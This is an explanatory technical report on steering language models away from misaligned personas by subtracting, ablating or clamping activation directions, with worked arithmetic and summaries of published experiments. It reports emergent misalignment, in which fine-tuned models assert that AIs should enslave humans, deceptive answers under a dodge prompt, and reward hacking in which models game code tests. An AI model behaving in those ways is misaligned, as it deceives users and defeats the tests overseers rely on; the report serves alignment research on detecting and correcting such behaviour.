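# Subtracting, projecting out or clamping a persona direction: how to steer a language model away from a misaligned persona

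## What is a persona direction, and what does steering against it mean?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The weights and prompt stay the same. When a model has slipped into a malicious or deceitful character, its operator can use steering to try to restore the ordinary assistant without retraining. If the bad character corresponds to a particular direction in the model's activations, subtracting, removing or limiting that direction might be enough.

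### Directions in the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers and passes that list up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the list. Each one reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in, and the running total is the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write a layer as two additions:

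h′ = h + attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Since layers only add to the residual stream, anything an experimenter adds at one layer stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them offsets it. Nadaf (2026) ran every measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

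To find a persona direction, researchers collect answers in which the model shows a bad trait and answers in which it doesn't. They record the residual stream at some layer for both sets, average each set, and subtract the average for the good answers from the average for the bad ones. The persona direction, v, is this difference scaled to length one, so it points towards the bad trait. A token's projection is the dot product v·h, a single number that measures how far the token's activation h lies along v.

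Such directions are usually called "persona vectors", a name that comes from Chen and colleagues (2025). According to Izawa and colleagues, that work used five pairs of system prompts (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation), one prompt to induce the trait and one to suppress it, and asked the model 20 questions under each prompt, for 200 answers in all. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, cite the work for the finding that linear directions can govern character traits. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, average over misaligned and aligned answers instead, which gives a direction for misalignment in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that decomposes an activation into many rarely active features.

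A difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers, which is seldom only character. Nadaf compared a small set of persona directions with a set of writing-style directions and measured an overlap of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would score about 0.0016. Most of the persona structure lies outside style, but removing it will probably also affect style a little, which is one reason to expect side effects even from a well-aimed intervention.

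### Models made misaligned on purpose

An ordinary released model shows almost no misaligned behavior for steering to remove. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that the original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to their test questions 0% of the time. So researchers first build a misaligned model, in one of two ways.

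One way is to exploit emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained only code with an unflagged security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some of those answers, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

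When the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching, the broad effect did not appear. The code was the same, so its content can't be the whole cause, and the researchers suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. On one reading, fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a character who would slip bad code to an unsuspecting user, and the model then answers other prompts as that character. The sparse-autoencoder work found a "toxic persona" feature that fits this account. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, and it was then active on prompts unrelated to coding.

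These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf points out that the 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, and that the same work reported 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rates also depend on the training data. Other groups have used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, and Betley and colleagues report rates of up to 40% from these. That leaves much more misaligned behavior for a steering experiment to reduce than insecure code usually produces in open models.

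Researchers disagree about how well such models represent misalignment that might arise by accident. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* uses an insecure-code model on the grounds that it shows how misalignment could arise unexpectedly in a realistic setting. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reproductions across many kinds of data and models, including reasoning models, but also reports an objection from Minder and colleagues (2026), who argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic proxy for full training and that experimenters should mix in benign data. The objection is particularly relevant to steering because a model fine-tuned only on bad advice may have an unusually clean and strong bad direction. If so, success in removing that direction would overstate how well steering works.

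The other way to get a misaligned model is to tell it to misbehave. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) uses malicious system prompts as a "controlled proxy" for misalignment. In its dishonesty test, the model plays someone who has made a specific mistake at work, and the affected user asks about it. Two versions of the system prompt differ only in the last instruction, which tells the model either to own up or to dodge the question. Llama-3.3-70B scored 93 out of 100 for honesty when told to own up and 24 when told to dodge. Steering has to recover that difference.

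This measurement is clean because the weights are the same at both ends of the scale. Its weakness is that the malicious instruction remains in the context, where the model can still attend to it, whereas a fine-tuned model's misalignment is in its weights. The proxy does seem to transfer to some extent. Herbster and colleagues applied the same honesty direction to a Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data, and honesty rose there as well.

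### Scoring the answers

Tens of thousands of answers are too many to grade by hand, so a second language model judges them. In the protocol that Betley and colleagues introduced, the judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, under a separate prompt, for coherence on the same scale. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. Other groups report the average trait score instead of using a cut-off. Herbster and colleagues use an honesty scale that runs from confident deception (0–14) to full disclosure (90–100).

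The judges are fairly reliable on clear cases. Drake and Eberstadt compared their judge with GPT-4o on 678 answers and found 97.8% agreement on which were misaligned. On another 100 answers, their judge agreed with the two researchers every time. Judges are less reliable on fine gradations. Nadaf found that the judge in that study used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly measured how often it gave one particular score.

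Papers also define "coherence" differently. Herbster and colleagues tell their judge to score only linguistic quality, meaning fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. Izawa and colleagues also lower the score for hallucination, so a confident fabrication in good English could score well on the first scale and badly on the second.

Coherence needs its own score because broken text is harmless. A model that emits strings of repeated syllables gives no dangerous advice, and a judge who looks only for the trait will record a cure. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, give the clearest demonstration, although they were steering towards misalignment. They added a harmful direction to Qwen3.5-27B at increasing strength and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent:

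| Strength | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

The zero at the bottom reflects a loss of coherence, not safety. Mean coherence had fallen from 94.05 at the weakest setting to 4.30, and only 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence threshold. Steering in the opposite direction can also lower the rate by making answers incoherent, and that drop is more misleading because the experimenter hopes to see the rate fall.

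Counting incoherent answers in the denominator of a misalignment rate can hide misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt reran the insecure-code recipe on an open coding model, 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, but only 4.8% of all answers. The two figures can differ much more in a model that steering has damaged. Nadaf steered a model past the point where its text stayed coherent and saw the overall misalignment rate drop, while 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned.

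Researchers therefore set a coherence limit and compare methods only within it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* steers a misaligned model as strongly as possible while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same limit. Herbster and colleagues require average coherence to be at least 90% of the well-behaved model's score. A setting could pass one rule and fail the other, because the first limits the share of incoherent answers while the second uses the average coherence of all answers.

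Capability tests are meant to detect damage that a fluent answer can hide. The most familiar is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. Izawa and colleagues found that it detected damage poorly. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the model's prose had already become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, did fall, but only after the prose had become incoherent. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, however, a fixed additive push lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers at the settings chosen as best.

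The studies used different models and methods, and perhaps steered different tokens during the test. An answer to a multiple-choice question is often a single letter, so steering has very little to act on if it isn't applied to the prompt. That probably explains part of the difference in their results, though neither group tested it. Either way, an unchanged MMLU score can't substitute for a coherence score, or vice versa.

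### Why the control is a random direction

A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes. Korznikov and colleagues (2025), whose results Cao and colleagues summarise, found that even random vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. So when behaviour changes after an experimenter edits the residual stream along v, the cause may be that particular direction or simply the disturbance. Experimenters can distinguish the two by repeating the experiment with a random vector of the same size at the same layers and tokens.

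Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. Without this control, one would have credited the persona direction with the whole effect, when random directions produced more than a third of it.

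A random control is easy to match in size when the edit adds or subtracts a vector, because both vectors can have the same length. Matching is harder when the edit removes a component, because the size of the edit then depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or about 1.4% of its length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Nadaf matched the number of directions, the layers and the operation, but acknowledges that the control did not match the share of the residual stream that the persona directions carry. A random projection that has no effect is still worth reporting, but it rules out less than a random subtraction that has no effect.

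### What there is to choose

Steering against a persona direction v can mean one of three operations. Additive subtraction takes the same multiple of v away from the activation at every treated token. Projection ablation removes each activation's component along v. Clamping sets the projection to a chosen value or keeps it within a limit, as Lu and colleagues do along the axis of the default assistant character. Published experiments rarely vary only the operation, so their results are hard to compare across papers.

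The layers also vary. Izawa and colleagues steer most traits in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 only, Cao and colleagues steer four adjacent layers out of 64, and Nadaf works at layers 18, 24 and 30.

Steering methods also differ in which tokens they edit. All-token steering applies the edit to both the prompt and the answer, while response-only steering applies it only to the tokens the model generates. Herbster and colleagues use both. Cao and colleagues edit the whole prompt and the first few generated tokens. The choice matters because attention lets each new token draw on the tokens before it, so an edit to the prompt can influence the entire answer. Under response-only steering, the new tokens still draw on an unedited prompt.

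## What does each operation do to an activation?

Subtraction, ablation and clamping all move an activation along the same line, the one that runs through v. They differ only in how far they move it. To compare them, split a token's activation into two parts:

h = r + pv

Here p is the projection of h onto v, and r is the rest of the token's activation at that layer, which is orthogonal to v. All three operations leave r unchanged and replace p with a new value p′, so the edited activation is h′ = h + (p′ − p)v.

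### The rules

| Operation | New activation h′ | New projection p′ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive subtraction | h − αv | p − α |
| Projection ablation | h − (v·h)v | 0 |
| Cap at τ | h − max(0, p − τ)v | min(p, τ) |
| Floor at τ | h + max(0, τ − p)v | max(p, τ) |
| Clamp to a value c | h + (c − p)v | c |

min(p, τ) is the smaller of the two numbers, and max(p, τ) is the larger. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) presents addition, the cap and the floor in this paired form. The paper is about reward hacking, in which a model games the tests that grade its code instead of solving the problem, but the algebra is the same for a persona.

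Subtraction shifts every token's projection onto v by the same amount. Two tokens whose projections differed by 6 still differ by 6 afterwards, and a later layer can still use that difference. Clamping to a value c sets every projection to c, which removes all differences along v. A cap at τ sets projections above τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged, so it removes only the differences above τ.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the clamp as two steps: remove the activation's component along the direction, then add back a constant multiple of the direction. Projection ablation is the case where that constant is zero. Ablation can also remove several directions together, as Nadaf does with a small set of persona directions. If the directions are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, this means subtracting the component along each one in turn.

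These formulas assume that v has length one. If v is an unscaled difference of averages with length 2, the ablation formula subtracts four times the true component, so a projection of 8 becomes −24 instead of 0. Subtraction still works with an unscaled vector, but the coefficient no longer equals the distance the activation moves. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between well-behaved and badly behaved answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) multiplies its direction vectors by coefficients without rescaling them first, so equal coefficients on different families of directions generally don't produce equal displacements.

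### Which way the direction points

Some researchers extract a direction v for the bad trait and subtract it, and others extract a direction g for the good trait and add it. If g = −v, these are identical, because h + αg = h − αv. Ablating either direction then gives the same result, because the two minus signs in (g·h)g cancel.

For one-sided clamps, reversing the direction's sign turns a floor into a cap. A token's projection on g is −p, so keeping that projection at or above t is the same as keeping p at or below −t. This causes some confusion over names. Lu and colleagues call their method "activation capping", but their axis points towards the default assistant, and their published rule keeps the projection from falling below τ. In this report's terms, that is a floor along the good direction, or equivalently a cap along the opposite direction. They note that replacing min with max in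 the formula gives a maximum instead.

Subtracting one vector is equivalent to adding another only if the two are exact opposites. Vectors that researchers extract separately for a bad trait and its apparent opposite may not be. Meek and colleagues computed one vector for sentences in which a model hacks its tests and another for sentences in which it declines to, each against the rest of the same transcript. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.35, whereas exact opposites would have −1. Both kinds of sentence tend to come late in the model's reasoning, when it has settled on what to do, so both vectors probably contain something like "about to act". Adding the decline vector would strengthen that shared part, while subtracting the hacking vector would weaken it. The researchers scaled both vectors to length one and took the difference, which cancels the shared part and leaves a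 single direction that they can add or subtract.

Herbster and colleagues also point their direction towards the good trait, and two of their methods are variations on a floor. Both act only on tokens whose projection is below a boundary m, which comes from a classifier trained to separate the good answers from the bad:

- *Steer-to-Target-Projection* moves such a token to a target value well inside the range of good answers.
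- *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* moves it across the boundary by an amount proportional to its distance from m. At strength 1 it lands at its mirror image, 2m minus its old projection.

At strength one half, the mirror rule moves the token exactly to m, so it acts as an ordinary floor. The target rule is discontinuous at its boundary. With a boundary at 0 and a target of 4, it moves a token at −0.1 to 4 but leaves a token at 0.1 unchanged, so two nearly identical activations end up far apart. The mirror rule avoids this because it barely moves a token just below the boundary.

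### Three tokens, three operations

Take three tokens with projections of 8, 2 and −1. The first is deep in the bad persona, the second is ordinary text, and the third lies slightly on the far side of zero. Let each have an orthogonal part r of length 10, so that by Pythagoras the length of the whole activation is the square root of 100 + p². Now apply a subtraction with α = 6, an ablation, and a cap at τ = 2. Each cell gives the projection, with the length of the activation in brackets:

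| | Persona token | Ordinary token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8 (12.81) | 2 (10.20) | −1 (10.05) |
| Subtraction, α = 6 | 2 (10.20) | −4 (10.77) | −7 (12.21) |
| Ablation | 0 (10.00) | 0 (10.00) | 0 (10.00) |
| Cap, τ = 2 | 2 (10.20) | 2 (10.20) | −1 (10.05) |

Subtraction and the cap have the same effect on the persona token, bringing it to the ordinary value of 2, but they differ on the other two tokens, which needed no correction. Subtraction takes the ordinary token to −4, lower than any of the three projections before the edit, and the third token to −7. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes fixed addition as neither preserving the activation's length nor adjusting to the individual token, unlike some other methods.

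Subtracting αv changes an activation's squared length by α² − 2αp, so the activation gets longer whenever p is less than half of α. With α = 6, this happens at every token whose projection is below 3. Ablation never lengthens an activation, and neither does a cap whose threshold is zero or higher.

Length matters because transformer layers normalise the residual stream before processing it. This rescales each activation to roughly the same size, so if one component grows, the others shrink relative to it. In the example, the subtraction lowers the orthogonal part's share of the third token's length from 99.5% (10 out of 10.05) to 82% (10 out of 12.21). The next layer therefore receives a weaker version of everything else the token carries, even though the subtraction left r unchanged. For the persona token the effect is reversed, and the orthogonal part's share rises from 78% to 98%.

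Ablation has a different fault. Unlike subtraction and the cap, it moves every token with a negative projection towards the persona. The third token moves only a little, from −1 to 0, but tokens with more negative projections move further.

The cap changes only the first token. Meek and colleagues compare interventions by their average push per token, counting unchanged tokens as zero. In the example, the average is 6 for subtraction, about 3.7 for ablation and 2 for the cap. Their full measure also divides by how much activations naturally vary in the direction of the edit, because the same push is more disruptive where activations vary little. For edits along the same v, this divides every average by the same number, so the ratios don't change.

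They give three reasons to expect fewer side effects from a cap: its edits are small, it edits only some tokens, and it puts a known limit on where activations can go. The third holds at any threshold, but the first two depend on how the threshold is calibrated. With τ = −8 in the example, the cap would move the three tokens by 16, 10 and 7, an average of 11, almost twice the push of the subtraction. Meek and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 down to −16 along their own direction.

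The numbers in the example are realistic in size. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers Llama-3.3-70B at layer 40 with coefficients from -12 to 12. The median activation at that layer has a length of 12.1, so the largest push was about as long as a typical activation. The behaviour being steered was harmless: whether the model asks a clarifying question instead of answering. The text stayed fluent at both extremes, but this may not hold for another direction or layer.

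### Why zero need not be neutral

Ablation sets the activation's projection onto v to zero, making the activation orthogonal to v. This may do more than remove the persona, because ordinary text may have a nonzero projection. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that the origin is not a meaningful default, because typical activations are often far from it and most behaviours are normally present to some degree.

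This can happen because researchers compute v as the difference between the average activations for bad and good answers. That difference shows how far apart the averages are, but not where they lie relative to zero. Suppose the bad answers have an average projection of 3 and the good ones −3. Zero is halfway between them, so ablation moves a typical bad answer only halfway to the good average. If the averages are 14 and 8, the difference is still 6 and v may be the same vector, but ablation overshoots the good average by 8. The worst case is when the averages are −2 and −8. Zero then lies beyond the bad average, so an ablation meant to remove the persona would push typical tokens further in its direction.

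The repair is to put back the mean projection of ordinary text, μ, after removing the token's own:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + μv, so p′ = μ

This is the clamp from the table of rules with c = μ. *SteeringSafety* (2025) includes it as "affine directional ablation" and takes the mean from examples that lack the trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* takes the mean from an instruction-tuned reference model, and cautions that replacing one component of the activation this way does not undo training. Researchers also have to choose a replacement value when they switch off whole components of a network to see what those components do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model and names the mean as a popular alternative.

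Replacing each token's component along v with the mean corrects the average but can still distort individual tokens. If ordinary text in the worked example averages 2, mean replacement sets all three tokens to 2. This corrects the persona token and leaves the ordinary token unchanged, but it raises the third token by 3, from −1 to 2, where plain ablation would have raised it by 1. Ordinary text varies along v for reasons that may have nothing to do with the persona, and any two-sided clamp erases that variation. A cap at τ = 2 lowers tokens above the mean to 2 and leaves the third token at −1.

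Experimenters can check for this problem before ablating anything by measuring the average projection of ordinary text onto the persona direction at the layer they plan to edit. If that average is close to zero compared with the gap between the projections of good and bad answers, plain ablation and mean replacement will have nearly the same effect.

### Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder provides another way to choose the direction and measure how strongly it is present. Its encoder computes the feature activations. Its decoder holds one vector per feature and approximates the original activation by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

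To clamp a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first encode and decode the activation and record the reconstruction error, which is the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. They then change the chosen feature's activation from a to c, decode again, and add the error back. Every feature they left alone contributes the same amount both times, so everything cancels except one term. With d for the feature's decoder vector, the result is

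h′ = h + (c − a)d

Without the error term, the model would continue from an imperfect copy of its activation, and the experimenter could not tell damage from the copy apart from the effect of the clamp. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gets the same result as c = 0 more directly, by subtracting ad from the original activation for each removed feature.

The formula resembles the clamp on a projection, except that a comes from an encoder with its own weights rather than from the dot product of h with d. In the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen use, the encoder also has a learned threshold for each feature, below which the activation counts as zero, so feature activations are never negative. Setting a "toxic persona" feature to zero therefore changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, and always pushes away from the feature on the rest. Because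 it can't move a token towards the persona, it resembles a cap more than a projection ablation.

Clamping the feature to a negative value c, however, adds the constant cd on every token where a is already zero. A persona feature is inactive on most tokens, so on those tokens a clamp to −5 subtracts 5d, just as additive subtraction would. Only the few tokens where the feature is active get a larger correction.

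Because the encoder and decoder have separate weights, the clamped feature may also have a value other than c if an experimenter feeds the edited activation back through the encoder.

"Steering with a feature" from a sparse autoencoder can mean several different operations. The main results in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, come from additive steering, which adds the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream. The benchmark also tests clamping the feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation, and "minimum clamping", which sets a floor by acting only when the feature is below its target.

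### Repeating the edit over several layers

So far each edit has happened once, at one layer. Many experiments repeat it at several, and here subtraction and projection part ways. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows a single added vector through the rest of the network. The final state after a push of −αv at some layer is

original activation at that layer − αv + everything the later layers write

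The later layers read an edited stream, so what they write can reinforce the push or partly cancel it.

Subtracting αv at ten layers adds a total of −10αv to the residual stream, not counting any change in what later layers write in response. Ablation, by contrast, is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice in a row gives the same result as doing it once. The first ablation sets the projection onto v to zero, so a second changes nothing unless a layer in between has written something along v.

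To continue the example, suppose that the layers between one edit and the next write 3 more units along v for the persona token and nothing for the ordinary one. The projections after each of three edits are then:

| | Persona token, starting at 8 | Ordinary token, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, α = 6 | 2, −1, −4 | −4, −10, −16 |
| Ablation | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cap, τ = 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

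After three subtractions, the ordinary token's component along v is longer than its orthogonal part. A coefficient that works at one layer therefore may not work when applied at several. Dividing α by n keeps the total subtraction constant across n layers. Ablation and the cap don't need this adjustment, because each new edit removes only what has built up since the previous one.

A single ablation, however, may not last. In the same example, the persona token would be back at 3 after one more group of layers and at 6 after two. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives this as its reason for projecting out its direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Doing so reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on another. Removing a random direction at every layer hardly changed these counts (19 and 23), but it changed the wording of 42 of the 50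 answers in the first set and 44 in the second. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the new wording came from the edit alone. Each removal takes away very little, but 80 in a row are evidently enough to change some close choices between words.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) accumulates edits on purpose, adding a vector at each of several successive layers so that later layers can't undo the steering. Lu and colleagues found that their clamp also had to act at multiple layers at once to have useful effects. A clamp guarantees its limit only at the point where it acts, and the next layer can move the projection past that limit. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* applies the Assistant-axis clamp without checking that the projections stayed within the limit, so it warns that a null result would be evidence against the procedure it tested, not against the axis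 itself.

The neat behaviour of repeated ablation also depends on using the same v at every layer. Researchers often compute a separate direction for each layer, as Lu and colleagues do. If two of these directions, v₁ and v₂, overlap without being identical, removing v₁ at one layer and v₂ at the next leaves a component of −(v₂·h)(v₁·v₂) along v₁, where h is the activation after v₁ has been removed. The second ablation therefore partly undoes the first. This component is small when the two directions are nearly parallel or nearly orthogonal.

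Since ablation is a linear operation, an engineer can also build it into the model permanently. A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some internal vector z by an output matrix W. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that projecting v out of the result is the same as using a different matrix:

Wz − v(v·Wz) = (W − vvᵀW)z

Doing this to every matrix that writes to the stream prevents the model from writing along v, with no extra computation when it runs. A constant subtraction doesn't depend on z, so no change to W can reproduce it, though a bias term could if the architecture has one. A cap can't be built into the weights, because it has to compare each token's projection with τ first.

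### How far each edit depends on the activation

Meek and colleagues sort steering methods by how much they depend on the activation they are editing, in three orders.

At order 0, the vector is fixed and the edit doesn't depend on the current token. Additive subtraction is the simplest case. Two refinements are also order 0 because they vary only the vector's strength. In one, a feedback controller resets the strength for each chunk of text based on earlier measurements. In the other, a test on the prompt decides whether to steer the whole answer. This test avoids steering harmless conversations, but once steering is on, every token in the answer gets the same edit, as in ordinary subtraction.

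An order-1 edit is proportional to a projection of the current activation. The general form is h′ = h + s(b·h)a, where b is the direction used to measure the activation, a is the direction of the edit, and s sets its strength. Setting a and b both to v and s to −1 gives projection ablation, while s = −½ would halve the projection without changing its sign. The edit has no effect on a token whose projection is zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* notes that, similarly, positive values of s amplify a feature but can't create one that was absent. Meek and colleagues also count learned methods as order 1; these find the directions through training rather than from a formula.

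Order 2 methods use the distribution of normal activations. They either move an activation back towards that distribution or intervene only when the activation falls outside it. They could detect a token whose activation is abnormal in a way v doesn't measure, but they require a good model of normal activations, whereas subtraction and ablation need little more than v.

The cap, which Meek and colleagues use throughout their experiments, has no row in this table because it falls between the orders. It changes nothing below the threshold τ. Above τ, the edit is p − τ, which grows linearly with the projection p, as an order 1 edit does. The cap checks the threshold at every token, unlike the prompt test at order 0. Replacing a projection with the mean also combines orders, since it is an order 1 removal followed by an order 0 addition of μv.

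## How large should a fixed subtraction be, and what goes wrong when it is too large?

The formula for additive subtraction, h − αv, does not specify the coefficient α. Experimenters find it by trial and don't all measure it in the same units.

### What a coefficient of 1 means

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, use a vector of length one, so α is the distance the activation moves. Izawa and colleagues leave the difference of averages unscaled, so a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the whole gap between the two behaviours' averages, as it does in Herbster and colleagues' experiments. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a LessWrong forum post, α is a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the edited layer.

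The same push can therefore have three different coefficients. Suppose the gap is 6 and a typical activation has length 12. A push of 6 then has a coefficient of 6 if it multiplies a unit vector, 1 if it is measured in units of the gap, and 0.5 if it is measured as a fraction of the activation's length.

The most natural unit for suppression is the gap between the average bad answer and the average good one in the extraction set, because subtracting it with a coefficient of 1 moves the bad average to the good one. But the size of the gap depends on how extreme the examples were. Izawa and colleagues get their bad answers from system prompts that call the model an evil assistant and ask for malice. A model fine-tuned on subtly bad medical advice may be much closer to the good average, in which case the same coefficient would overshoot. Measuring the subtraction as a fraction of the activation's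 length shows how large the disturbance is, but not how it compares with the persona's strength.

Raw distances aren't comparable between models. Activations at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B have a median length of 12.1, while those at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B have a length of about 400. A push of length 12 is about as long as a typical activation in the Llama model, but only 3% as long as one in the Gemma model.

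A subtraction size measured in units of the gap doesn't carry over between layers either. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added ten personality vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at five layers, always with a coefficient of 1. Without steering, the ten trait scores averaged 49.4 out of 100. Steering brought the average to 50.5 at layer 5, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The "careless" vector gave a score of 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions in the same model change abruptly when the attention step of layer 20 writes to the residual stream, and then stay nearly constant. Steering earlier probably acts on a representation that is still incomplete, while steering later leaves fewer layers to respond.

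### Running the sweep

Since neither the layer nor the coefficient transfers, experimenters search over both. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical search for amplifying a trait. The researchers took two candidate layers from earlier work, 16 and 20, and tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at each. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest trait score, then tried coefficients on either side of it in steps of 0.1. To suppress a trait, an experimenter would look for the lowest trait score instead. The researchers used only five test questions per setting in the first round, so small differences between settings may be mostly chance.

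*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the coefficient α that gives a target coherence. It starts with the range from 0 to 10, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that should contain the target, repeating until the range is narrower than 0.01. Different methods' trait scores can then be compared at equal coherence, which is fairer than comparing them at equal α. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as α rises. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that it did for coefficients from 1 to 20, and that it was close to zero by 20. Trait expression rose at first and then fell, with a lower peak and an earlier decline for misaligned behaviours than for writing styles.

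Bhandari and colleagues choose layers without generating any answers. They give the model a tiny push at each layer on neutral prompts and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They use the most responsive layer for every prompt involving that trait, with a weight of 0.8, and add a second layer, chosen separately for each prompt, with a weight of 0.2. This method takes little compute, but it measures how sensitive the model is at a layer, not whether the trait changes. A layer could score well because any push there has a large effect. They set the coefficient α to the highest value that keeps average fluency at 3.5 or more on a scale from 1 to 5.

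### When the push is too strong

Izawa and colleagues tested both amplifying and suppressing traits. To amplify a trait, they requested ordinary good behaviour in the system prompt and added the trait's vector. To suppress it, they requested the trait in the prompt and subtracted the vector. They used six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a defeatist "loser") in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied the vector only at tokens the model generated.

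Strong steering reduced coherence in both directions, but coherence fell at smaller coefficients and more steeply when the researchers amplified a persona than when they subtracted it. Under subtraction, it began to fall only at coefficients larger than suppression required. The researchers think this is because amplification takes the model far from the text it normally generates, whereas subtraction takes it back towards ordinary answers. An experimenter can still easily miss the point at which the coefficient becomes too large, because the trait score is already near zero.

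The researchers print sample answers from Qwen with their scores. These are all amplification, with the vector added on top of a prompt that already asks for the trait, and each row gives one answer per persona:

| Coefficient | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
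| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

When the subtraction reached 2.5, the humorous answer, which was supposed to explain recycling, consisted largely of the word "like". At the same setting, the defeatist answer got its best trait score but was least coherent, so choosing the setting by trait score alone would have selected the worst text.

As described earlier, MMLU did not detect this kind of collapse, and perplexity was unreliable too. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and here the researchers used the unsteered model to score the steered answers. In Qwen, perplexity worsened about as much under subtraction as under amplification, although coherence did not. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely. Perplexity may be unreliable partly because endless repetition is easy to predict, so a broken text can have low perplexity.

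Izawa and colleagues think the damage comes from where the edit is made. The residual stream holds the output of every earlier layer, so a difference of averages taken there also picks up much that is unrelated to the persona, and a large coefficient multiplies all of it. They instead steer only a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. To choose them, they looked for the layer where the persona direction changes abruptly and ranked its heads by their contribution to the persona vector in that layer's attention output. Three heads stood out in each model, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and they were mostly the same for every persona. Switching off the top-ranked heads sharply lowered the trait score without hurting coherence or MMLU, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

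The table compares the two sites for suppression. The score covers only settings with a coherence of at least 80, and higher means more suppression:

| Persona | Qwen: residual stream | Qwen: three heads | Llama: residual stream | Llama: three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 98.6 | 100.0 | 42.5 | 99.8 |
| Sycophantic | 73.2 | 90.1 | 42.2 | 90.6 |
| Hallucinating | 33.6 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 89.2 |

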